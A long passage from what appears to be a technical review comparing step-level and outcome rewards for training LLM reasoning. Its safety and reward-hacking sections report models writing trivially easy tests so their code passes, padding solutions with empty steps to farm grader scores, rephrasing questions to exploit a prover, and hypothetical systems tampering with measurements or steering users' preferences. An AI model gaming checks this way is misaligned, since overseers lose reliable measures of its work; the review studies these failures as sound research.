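- Soft label: yᵢ = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / N.

They then trained a PRM on the hard labels, with eight continuations per step. On 160 steps that they had also labelled by hand, the hard label was right 86% of the time with four continuations, but its accuracy fell as they added more. A hard label marks a step as good if any continuation succeeds, so a wrong step that the completer can recover from 20% of the time will be marked good 59% of the time with four continuations and 83% of the time with eight. Soft labels don't have this problem and moved closer to human judgement with more continuations, though the choice of label made little difference to the trained PRM.

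Unlike Lightman and colleagues, they used their PRM for reinforcement learning. Mistral-7B, a small open model, reached 84.1% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH when trained on step rewards, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% when trained on an ORM's score. These gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't include a reward based only on checking the final answer.

Pisano and Navigli object that such labels measure how useful a step is, not whether it is correct. A sound step gets a bad label if it begins an approach that the completer can't finish. In the ten-step problem, a model that gets the first step right still has only one chance in 512 of finishing. If it acts as its own completer, all eight continuations fail about 98% of the time, and the right step gets the same label as a wrong one. Sampling from each step also takes a lot of computing power, and on the hardest problems it produces too few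 successes, the same shortage that made the answer reward useless. A stronger completer would help, if the developer has one.

Some methods label steps with less computation. *AutoPSV* (2024) describes training a grader on final answers and tracking how its confidence changes from one step to the next. If confidence falls past a set threshold, the method treats that step as the first error. It needs no continuations, but the labels depend on how accurately the grader scores partial solutions.

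Pisano and Navigli avoid estimates by using planning puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, that a conventional search program can solve exactly. The program gives each move one of five scores, from 0 for an illegal move to 1 for a move on a shortest solution. This produced about a million labelled steps. Adding them to PRM800K and the *Math-Shepherd* data produced better graders, including for problems outside mathematics. The method gives exact labels only for problems that the program can solve.

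### Rewarding progress

A soft label gives the chance of success after a step, which depends on the earlier steps as well. A careless step in a nearly finished solution may leave a 70% chance of success, while an excellent step in a poor one may raise the chance from 10% to 30%. A reward based on the soft label would favour the careless step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward should instead be the change:

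A(step) = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step),

where Q is the probability of eventually reaching the right answer. In reinforcement learning, this is the advantage of the step. The excellent step in the example scores +0.20, whatever the state of the solution before it.

Q has to be somebody's probability of success, and the choice matters a great deal. If it is that of the policy in training, the progress reward adds nothing, because a standard policy-gradient update already works out the policy's own advantages from the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, which they call the prover, and give each step the effective reward

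Q_policy + α × A_prover,

where α sets the weight on progress. They train a network to predict the prover's advantages so that they don't have to sample continuations throughout the run.

A prover that almost never succeeds is no use, because its chance of success stays near zero whatever the step. A very strong prover is little better, because it can solve the problem from nearly anywhere. For example, suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 10% to 20%, and the prover is the same policy with K attempts, succeeding if at least one of them does. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 34% to 59%, so the step's reward is +0.25. With K = 32, it rises from 97% to 99.9%, so the reward is only about +0.03. In tests where the grader guided a search for solutions, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

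The same pattern appeared in a toy task that involved writing a hidden sequence of five tokens. Training with progress rewards was ten times as sample-efficient as training on outcomes alone, but only when the prover's strength was intermediate.

In their main experiment, Setlur and colleagues trained two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on mathematics. Progress rewards improved test accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the samples. By the researchers' account, earlier automatic PRMs had produced gains of 1–2% in reinforcement learning. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models, even though the models being trained soon surpassed it, so a step grader can be useful without being better at mathematics than the policy.

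Compared with models trained on outcomes alone, models trained with progress rewards also solved many more of the problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. In a later essay, Setlur and Kumar attribute the difference to a "rich-gets-richer" effect. With outcome rewards, training mostly repeats whatever has already worked, whereas a progress reward can encourage a promising step in an attempt that fails.

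This is the best evidence for using step rewards in training, but it comes from fairly small models and a narrow set of problems. Setlur and Kumar themselves link the weak results of outcome rewards to such conditions, particularly short limits on answer length, and R1-Zero's limit was much longer. No one knows how to choose a good prover as the policy changes. Training can also fail completely if the reward is poorly chosen. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, rather than by how much the step changed that chance, the models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can succeed from a rephrased question, so every rephrasing scored well.

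### Is outcome feedback really harder to learn from?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, a learner that sees only final results doesn't need far more data than one that is rewarded at each step, although the credit assignment argument seems to imply that it would.

Their main theorem is about learning from a fixed collection of past attempts. Each attempt has a total reward, which is the sum of unknown rewards for its steps. The learner looks for a step-reward function whose sums come as close as possible to the recorded totals, then uses it as if someone had supplied the step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a policy π is at most a constant times

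H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n ).

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, and |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio, over every action in every situation, of how often π takes the action to how often it appears in the data. Learning from step rewards also requires good coverage, so a learner that has only the totals does worse by at most a factor that grows polynomially with H.

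The result is surprising because many different sets of step rewards can add up to the same total, so one step could be scored too high and another too low without changing it. But if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes and then go different ways, the step rewards have to add up correctly for every combination of routes in and out, which leaves little room for large errors.

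Suppose a game has ten rounds with two possible moves in each, and the points for a move depend only on the round. If the data come from random play, a perfect player's move appears in half of the recorded games in every round, so C = 2. The player's whole sequence of moves appears in only one game in 1,024. Earlier analyses depended on the coverage of whole sequences, so they would use 1,024 for this game where the theorem uses 2.

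This argument is weaker for written reasoning than for the game. In written reasoning, the situation includes everything the model has written so far, so two attempts that begin differently never reach the same situation. By the tenth step, the ratio for a single action is 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of coverage are essentially the same for language models working token by token. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is weak when the data contain few attempts that get far along a right path, as in the ten-step problem.

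The theorem also doesn't cover how a model should collect new attempts, where step rewards have their clearest advantage because they let a model improve before its first success. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same three authors and Fan Chen, addresses that question. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes alone when a single dataset could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which a learner that sees only outcomes needs exponentially more attempts as the reward becomes more complex. With a reward for each step, the growth is roughly quadratic. The problem is artificial, and real mathematics may be easier, but the result rules out any general claim that outcome feedback is just as good.

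A proof by Jia and colleagues also supports progress rewards. It shows that a developer can use the advantages of any policy as step rewards without changing which policy is best, whereas rewarding the chance of success itself can favour a worse one. This fits what happened to the models that learned to rephrase the question. However, the proof covers only which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it, and a badly chosen prover can still make progress very slow.

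### The safety argument

Some researchers prefer feedback on steps mainly because it can be given when outcomes are unavailable, rather than because it speeds up learning. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that developers should supervise an AI system's process and not its outcomes. Ought was building an AI research assistant, and many of the tasks it cared about, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, have no outcome that could be used for training. People often trust a process without seeing results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

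The larger worry among advocates of rewarding each step is that a capable system trained on outcomes will learn to manipulate the measurement. If tampering with a sensor is easier than doing the job, training will eventually favour tampering. A system would have less incentive to do this if people judged each of its steps on its merits. Its reasoning should also stay understandable, because people reward steps they can follow. The post *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and presents one version as a modest way to avoid accidentally rewarding dangerous behaviour.

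Uesato and colleagues make the same argument with a hypothetical assistant. If training rewards the assistant for users' total satisfaction over many conversations, it may learn to steer people toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action as it happens, the assistant could still influence their preferences, but a later change in those preferences couldn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. Their experiments couldn't test this because they used maths word problems, which give the model nothing to tamper with.

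Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this in small artificial settings in *MONA*. In one, a Gemini model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Each stage had its own reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of good tests.

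Separate step rewards did not prevent this because ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards that follow. Writing easy tests paid off at the next stage. The process-reward version of GRPO does the same thing when it adds up the scores of all later steps. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later rewards and gives action *a* in situation *s* only

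r(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's judgement, made in advance, of how much the action will help later on. The MONA model got a lower measured reward than the ordinary one, but its code was much better. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, in their formal model, the agent has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action in front of it.

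For this to work, the approval must not depend on what happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which come from completing the solution and checking the answer. They show that multi-step reward hacking can return when approval depends on outcomes. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues also come from sampled outcomes, so they fail the same condition. So the step labels with the best results in training don't meet the safety argument's requirement.

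### The limits of human judgement

One objection is that a system rewarded for steps that people approve of will learn only what people can judge. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip layout design. A developer can train a system on the measured power use and area of finished layouts, but judging each placement would take detailed expert knowledge. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it.

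Farquhar and colleagues use that example themselves, and accept that MONA keeps a model from learning excellent strategies that people can't understand, along with harmful ones. In January 2025, they judged that the risks from existing systems were too limited to justify this loss, and recommended only studying the method for use in much more capable systems. Ought also acknowledges that training a whole system on its results will nearly always score best on any single measure, as it did in computer vision and language processing. One reader replied that people's limited time might be better spent specifying the desired outcome more carefully.

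MONA's designers rely on the same limit of human judgement that Silver and Sutton object to. Whether that limit is worthwhile depends on how far a developer can trust the measure of success. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback elsewhere. A contest problem with a numerical answer comes close to having such a measure, as long as nobody needs to rely on the steps that lead to the answer.

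## The case for combining answer checks with learned scores

A third position is to keep the answer check and add a learned score. The check determines which answers are right, and the learned score is used either to rank answers that got the same result or to divide the credit for an answer among its steps. If this works, developers get detailed feedback from a trained grader without allowing its scores to override the answer check.

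The simplest combination is a weighted average, and it works badly. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tried three weightings on a 4-billion-parameter model in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. On tests with easily checked answers, the resulting models scored 55.9% to 58.7%, while a model trained on the answer check alone scored 58.3%. One problem is that an average can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. If the check counts for a tenth of the reward, a wrong answer with a learned score of 0.9 gets 0.81, and a right answer with a learned score of 0.2 gets 0.28. The more successful methods limit what the learned score can change.

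### Keeping the score within bounds

Tao and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, squeeze the learned scores into two narrow bands. Their method, HERO, separates the right answers in a group from the wrong ones and rescales the learned scores in each set, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If u is an answer's rescaled score, its reward is

−α + 2αu for a wrong answer, and (1 − β) + 2βu for a right one.

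For easily checked problems, HERO sets α and β to 0.05. Wrong answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and right answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, so a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. HERO also gives more weight to problems where the learned scores vary widely. The scores come from a 7-billion-parameter reward model that rates whole answers, so HERO changes how answers rank but doesn't divide credit among their steps.

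After training on 2,000 easily checked problems with the combined reward, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.0% on four tests of the same kind, compared with 58.3% when trained with the answer check alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. The lead over the answer check was larger on two tests with answers in awkward formats, where the averages were 66.3% and 57.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model gained a little over two points on each kind of test.

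Some of the benefit may come from right answers that the checker rejects. On a set of hard-to-check problems, the best of three rule-based checkers accepted only 68.4% of right answers and no wrong ones. With HERO, a right answer in an unexpected format lands in the lower band, but a good learned score can still place it above the real mistakes. Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the right ones. On easily checked tests, using learned scores only for right answers raised the average from 59.4% to 60.3%, while using them only for wrong answers raised it to 61.4%.

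### When every answer is wrong

A learned score can help most when every attempt in a group is wrong. *VeriGate* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed on every attempt at 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. After one pass of answer-only training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

Suppose that a group consists of these four wrong answers, with invented scores from a grader that likes neat work:

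| Answer | Learned score | Advantage from the answer check | Advantage with HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neat, but starts from a false assumption | 0.80 | 0 | +1.41 |
| B: guesses a formula | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| C: stops halfway | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| D: unusual, and sound until a slip in the last line | 0.40 | 0 | −1.41 |

The answer check produces no update here, so any ranking has to come from the learned score. A better grader would rank D first, and the model would learn something from a group that answer-only training learns nothing from. Training on this grader's scores instead makes the model more likely to make the false assumption and less likely to try the nearly successful approach. Both the potential benefit and the bias arise because the learned score alone determines the ranking, with no signal from the answer check to correct it.

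HERO's narrow bands don't weaken this effect. The four rewards are 0.05, 0, 0 and −0.05, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies these small gaps, so the resulting advantages are larger than those in a group where half the answers are right. The bands stop a wrong answer from outranking a right one, but they don't limit the grader's influence when every answer in the group is wrong.

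Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a real case resembling answer A. A model had to maximise (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed all four were equal and got 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4. The argument was orderly, and a step grader gave it 0.736, well above the average of 0.643 for the wrong answers in its group.

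Their method, PROGRS, subtracts that average from every wrong answer's score and leaves the scores of right answers as they are. An answer's advantage is then

Aᵢ = (advantage from the answer check) + λ × (centred score),

where λ sets the weight of the learned score. The orderly mistake gets a centred score of 0.736 − 0.643 = 0.093. Across the group, the centred scores of the wrong answers add up to zero, so wrong answers as a whole gain nothing from the grader. PROGRS also doesn't divide the centred scores by their standard deviation, so small differences stay small. With λ = 1, answers A and D in the table would get +0.20 and −0.20. But the orderly mistake still ends up with a positive advantage if nobody in its group found the maximum.

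When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues apply centring, they subtract a constant only from wrong answers. On average this makes wrong answers less likely, which is probably the main reason centring helps. They argue that centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise, which would be true if they subtracted the constant from every answer.

With eight answers per problem, PROGRS brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 68.4% for answer-only training. Without centring, the score was 67.8%, slightly worse than using no step scores. PROGRS also lowers a solution's score when the grader's confidence fluctuates between neighbouring steps. Removing this penalty lowered the MATH-500 result by about three points, but the penalty could also lower the scores of solutions that recover from a false start.

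### Switching the grader on only when needed

*VeriGate* uses a stricter rule. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, only the answer check counts. If every answer is right, there is no update. A process reward model takes over only when every answer is wrong. For step j of answer i, the method adds up the scores of that step and all later ones,

cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + (score of the last step),

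and gives every token in the step the advantage (cᵢⱼ − c̄) / σ(c), where c̄ and σ(c) are the mean and standard deviation of these sums across the group.

How a method scores right answers affects how far the original objection to learned graders applies to it. In the earlier example of 16 right answers, the grader slightly preferred the familiar method. HERO would stretch that small gap across its whole upper band, and GRPO would then penalise the unfamiliar solutions as heavily as it would without the answer check. PROGRS would give the unfamiliar solutions a slightly smaller bonus, and VeriGate would leave the rewards for all 16 unchanged.

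Restricting the grader in this way improved test results substantially. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 10.0% on six maths tests when the product of the step scores was the reward on every problem, and 26.7% when that product was the reward only in groups where every answer was wrong. The full method, which gives each step its own advantage, averaged 27.8%.

The gain over answer-only training is smaller than the relative percentages suggest. *VeriGate* reports average relative improvements of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the larger model went from 6.67% to 10.00%, a 50% relative improvement that amounts to one extra question out of 30. In percentage points, the average score rose by 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. Dr. GRPO, a variant that uses only the answer check, already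 raised the smaller model's average by 1.8 points.

Adding later steps' scores to each step's own is also questionable, because if scores are always positive, the sum grows with the number of steps. A ten-step solution that scores 0.5 throughout has a sum of 5 at its first step, while a four-step solution that scores 0.9 throughout has only 3.6. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that such sums amplify a grader's errors and let a model exploit steps with undeservedly high scores. *VeriGate* argues that they smooth out the errors instead, and its smaller model did better with the sums (27.8% versus 25.3%). It also proves that adding the same amount to every sum in a group changes nothing. But the proof doesn't cover even a grader that scores every step 0.1 too high, since this adds 1.0 to the ten-step solution's sum at its first step and 0.4 to the four-step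 solution's.

A more basic difficulty is that the gate relies on the grader for all-wrong groups, which come mostly from hard problems, where the grader is least reliable. *VeriGate* tested a strong process reward model and found that its scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions got low scores. The paper acknowledges that a grader's systematic biases can still affect updates from all-wrong groups.

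They also trained the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH problems that it had failed on every attempt. The share of right answers on those problems stayed close to zero, with or without the learned scores. But the VeriGate model scored 35.0% on MATH-500, compared with 20.0% after answer-only training on the same problems. The step scores clearly helped, but there is little sign that they taught the model to solve the problems it had previously failed.

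### Learning the scores from the answer check

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, do without step labels or a separate stage of grader training. Their method, PRIME, uses an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It begins with two identical copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, never changes. The other becomes the grader, and the reward for a token is

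r(token) = β × log [ P_grader(token) / P_reference(token) ],

where both probabilities take account of the problem and the text so far. With β = 0.05, a token that has a probability of 0.6 under the grader and 0.3 under the reference gets +0.035. Adding up these rewards gives a score for the whole answer, and training makes that total high for answers the checker accepts and low for answers it rejects. In learning to predict the verdict, the grader also spreads it over the tokens. Nothing guarantees that it spreads it correctly.

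In PRIME, a token's advantage has one part from the answer check and another from the token rewards that follow. PRIME normally keeps only problems with both right and wrong sampled answers, so its gains must come from better credit assignment in groups where the answer check already provides a training signal, rather than from groups where every answer is wrong.

PRIME keeps updating the grader on the policy's latest answers, which mattered more than giving the grader a good start. Cui and colleagues trained another grader in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then froze it. It was accurate at first but became less so as the policy changed. The updated grader, which started as a plain copy of the model, improved during training and produced a better policy. This result supports the argument of *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that developers should judge step graders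 by the policies trained with them.

After 240 steps, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and programming tests, and one trained with the answer check alone averaged 36.9%. Both started from 28.8%, so the answer check accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 28% longer, so PRIME needed about half the time overall. PRIME's advantage persisted in a run of 800 steps and in another with 16 answers per problem instead of 4.

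Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning*, give the learned score even less power. Their method, OREAL, trains a network on the checker's verdicts to give each token a value w, then turns w into a weight:

max(2σ(w) − 1, 0) in a right answer, and max(1 − 2σ(w), 0) in a wrong one.

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A token with w = 2 has a weight of 0.76 in a right answer and 0 in a wrong one. Because no weight is negative, the learned score can shrink a token's update to zero but can't reverse it. With a GRPO-style advantage, a group of four wrong answers would still produce no update, so OREAL avoids the bias in the worked example by giving up the benefit of learning from such groups.

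OREAL raised the MATH-500 score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on R1's solutions, from 92.8% to 94.0%. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with OREAL reached 95.0%. These results come from the full method, which includes a 72-billion-parameter model that helps the rule-based checker recognise right answers, so they don't show how much the token weights contributed.

### When the answer check adds little

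A sufficiently good grader might make the answer check almost unnecessary. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a reward model to estimate h(t), the probability that step t makes the solution unrecoverable, given that no earlier step did. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, rewards each step with

r(t) = log(1 − h(t)).

If three steps have h values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the chance that the solution survives all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405. The step rewards are −0.11, −0.69 and −0.11, which add up to the logarithm of 0.405. The middle step therefore receives most of the penalty. Step rewards are never positive, so a model can't increase its total reward by adding steps.

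With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the average score across six maths tests was 43.7% with the answer check alone, 48.5% with the learned reward alone, and 49.7% with both. On four of the tests, adding the check to the learned reward raised the average from 56.2% to 59.5%. The overall gain was smaller because the other two tests are AIME exams with 30 questions each, and on one of them the learned reward happened to do much better alone. The reward model also learned from *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels, which come from checking final answers, so it still partly depends on known answers. Two other step graders averaged only about 37% without the check, which suggests that most developers would be unwise to drop it.

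A direct comparison from July 2026 seems to count against combining the rewards at all. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using GRPO and the same settings for five rewards:

| Weight on steps | Weight on the final answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
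| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |

Every mixture did worse than the step reward alone, and adding a small amount of step reward did worse than adding none. But these mixtures are weighted averages, which also failed for Tao and colleagues, and the step reward isn't a learned score. A program compares the model's calculations with those in a reference solution and rewards the share that match. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually produces the answer, so the step reward already includes much of the answer check. The step reward also requires a worked solution to every problem and penalises valid methods that use different calculations, a preference that supporters of answer-only rewards want to avoid.

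The study's findings on reasoning quality are less clear. According to its abstract, the step reward led to more valid reasoning, but on 45 questions, only 22% of the solutions were valid after step-only training, compared with 40% after answer-only training. The mixture with 90% step reward did best, at 60%. With so few questions and such a small model, these results justify little more than further tests of mixtures.

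### Model size, computing power and outside knowledge

The controlled comparisons mostly favour the combined methods, although each used its own set of tests, so the rows below can't be compared with one another:

| Method | Policy size (billions of parameters) | Answer check alone (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 7 | 36.9 | 41.0 |
| HERO | 4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| VeriGate | 1.5 | 24.8 | 27.8 |
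| VeriGate | 7 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| PROGRS | 1.5 | 30.7 | 35.6 |
| PROGRS, with half as many samples as the answer-only run | 7 | 42.6 | 42.1 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 7 | 43.7 | 49.7 |

None of these models has more than 7 billion parameters, and all come from the Qwen family. The tests also overlap heavily, with many using MATH-500, AMC and AIME problems. Several teams independently found gains of three to five points, so the gains are unlikely to be pure luck, but they may depend on conditions their experiments share.

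In most cases, the baselines also had less computing power, because both runs sampled the same number of answers and the combined method ran a grader on top. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that their efficiency figures don't fully count the grader's computation, which can add substantially to training. They used a 7-billion-parameter grader to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and the same computing power could have generated many more answers. Cui and colleagues did measure the extra time, and their method still outperformed the baseline after accounting for it.

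A grader several times the size of the policy also brings in outside knowledge, so a gain might show only that a small model can learn from a bigger one, as R1's example solutions had already shown. The gains for both VeriGate and PROGRS were smaller when the policy was as big as the grader. This is consistent with outside knowledge explaining part of the gains, although a stronger policy also has less room to improve. PRIME is better evidence here because its grader starts as a copy of the policy, but in Zhang and colleagues' own comparison it averaged 44.5%, less than a point above the answer check.

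No large laboratory appears to have published a test of combined rewards at the scale of its leading models. Tao and colleagues include researchers at Meta, but the larger model they tested has only 8 billion parameters. In 2025, Cui and colleagues observed that leading models still relied mainly on checkable answers and had made no meaningful progress with denser rewards. DeepSeek's V4 uses both kinds of reward but assigns them to different tasks. Lack of software doesn't explain the absence of published tests, because veRL, an open-source training library, had added the method from *PRIME* (2025) by March 2025, according to the paper's code page. Laboratories may be using combined rewards without describing them, or they may have found that the gains disappear in larger models.

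## What happens when training pushes against a learned reward

DeepSeek's main objection to learned rewards was reward hacking, which is a much bigger risk in training than in ranking finished answers. Suppose one wrong answer in a thousand gets a perfect score because of a quirk in the grader. A developer who samples 16 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will see such an answer less than 2% of the time. A training run with 512 answers per step, like R1-Zero's, will produce one about every second step. Training then makes similar answers more common, and they get high scores too. A grader that is accurate on ordinary solutions can therefore still fail as a reward.

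### How adding up scores rewards padding

When training adds up positive step scores, as VeriGate does, a longer solution can collect a higher total. For example, a solution with five good steps at 0.9 each and a right answer worth 1 more gets 5.5, while one with twelve steps of padding at 0.8 each and a wrong answer gets 9.6. The problem comes from adding up the scores, since the grader correctly scored every good step above every padded one. If the right answer earned 5 points instead of 1, the good solution would still get only 9.5, and with an even larger reward, a solution with more padding could still beat it.

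Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) observed this in practice in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, now outdated, on maths problems. Rewarding only correct final answers raised its accuracy on the MATH test from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding a score from an outcome reward model (ORM) made no difference. Adding step scores from a process reward model (PRM) reduced accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the data, even though a correct answer counted five times as much as a perfect step.

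One of the resulting solutions began with the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored between 0.96 and 0.98 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were just a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji. The PRM gave these low scores of 0.12 to 0.20, but each one still added to the total, which reached 146.

Simple corrections for length were not enough. Gao and colleagues standardised the step scores, as *DeepSeekMath* had done, and got 29.7% after two passes but 12.4% after five. They also tested dividing the total score by the solution's length and subtracting a fixed penalty for each step. Under either rule, a solution padded with enough repetition could still outscore the reference solution.

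### Rewards that padding can't raise

The problem is older than language models. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide learning. They traced some well-known failures to bonuses that lack a particular form:

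F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For written reasoning, s is the text before a step and s′ is the text after it. Φ, the potential, can be any score for how promising the text looks. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and setting it to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. Each bonus is then the change in the potential, so over a whole solution the intermediate terms cancel:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀.

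A cyclist who rides in a loop gains on the way towards the goal and loses the same amount on the way back. Ng and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best, even if the potential is nonsense. Any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy score best, unless the task has a special structure that prevents it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that this includes a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, which can't accumulate but can still change which attempt scores highest.

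When attempts have a fixed maximum length, the proof also requires the potential to be zero at the end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains. Every solution to the same problem then gets the same total bonus, −Φ₀, so padding a solution doesn't increase its bonus. The guarantee holds even if the potential changes over time, so a developer can keep improving the grader during training.

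This condition is easy to overlook. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses shaping theory to justify adding a learned grader's reasoning score to GRPO. Its step bonuses add up to the grader's score for the finished response, which generally isn't zero. A response can't accumulate bonuses just by adding steps, but two correct responses can still get different rewards, so the grader influences which of them training favours.

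Meeting the condition also has a drawback when training credits each step with its own bonus and all later ones, as the process-reward version of GRPO does. Those bonuses add up to −Φ(s), which depends only on the text before the step. They may make training less noisy, but on average they don't favour one next step over another. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues avoid this by crediting each step only with the change it makes.

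Other repairs keep more of the grader's influence and limit how much it can add. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is worth only as much as its worst step:

value of the steps = min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

Every step up to and including the worst one gets that step's score as its credit, and later steps get none. Developers who use a PRM to rank finished answers usually score each solution by its worst step, so this rule trains the model toward the same objective.

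Gao and colleagues propose two other rules. Clip sets a threshold η and replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0). Scores at or above the threshold become zero and lower ones become negative, so extra steps can never raise the total. Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one, and drops the score of the last step. When the rewards are summed, the differences cancel and only the first step's score remains. Delta resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee, because the first step's score can vary from one solution to another.

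The table applies each rule to the two solutions from the example, with a threshold of 0.85 for Clip and a starting potential of 0.5 for shaping:

| Rule | Five good steps, right answer | Twelve padded steps, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 | 9.6 |
| Minimum | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Clip | 0 + 1 = 1 | 12 × (−0.05) = −0.6 |
| Delta | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Potential-based shaping | −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | −0.5 |

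All the repairs rank the right solution first. But with the minimum, Clip or Delta, the ranking still depends on the grader's accuracy. If the twelve wrong steps had scored 0.95 each, the minimum rule would have ranked them above the five good ones, and only the answer check would have kept the right solution ahead.

### High scores for convincing mistakes

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that graders often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong, and attributes this partly to the training data. In OpenAI's PRM800K dataset, 73.1% of the steps are correct, but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a single wrong step spoils a solution. If each step were right 73.1% of the time, independently of the others, only about 15% of six-step solutions would be free of mistakes. A grader trained on the individual steps gets far more correct examples than wrong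 ones, and could be right 73% of the time by approving every step.

The paper reports that on PRMBench, a test for step graders, a widely used 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family recognised 95% of the correct steps but only 31% of the wrong ones. Its weakest category was simplicity, which covers detecting redundant and circular steps, where it scored 52.1, compared with 71.0 on soundness.

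GenPRM-7B, a grader that writes out its assessment in words, tends to be too strict rather than too generous. It correctly labelled 74% of the wrong steps but only 52% of the correct ones. The imbalance in the data may matter less than the paper suggests. Further training the Qwen grader on equal numbers of right and wrong steps, with the usual training objective, lowered its false-positive rate only from 69.3% to 67.3%.

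The paper proves that false positives limit how much a developer can gain by sampling more answers. Suppose that a fraction p of a model's answers are right, and that a grader accepts every right answer and a fraction a of the wrong ones. Out of all the answers, it accepts p + (1 − p)a. With enough samples, at least one accepted answer is almost certain to appear, and the developer picks one of those. The chance that it is right approaches

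p / (p + (1 − p)a).

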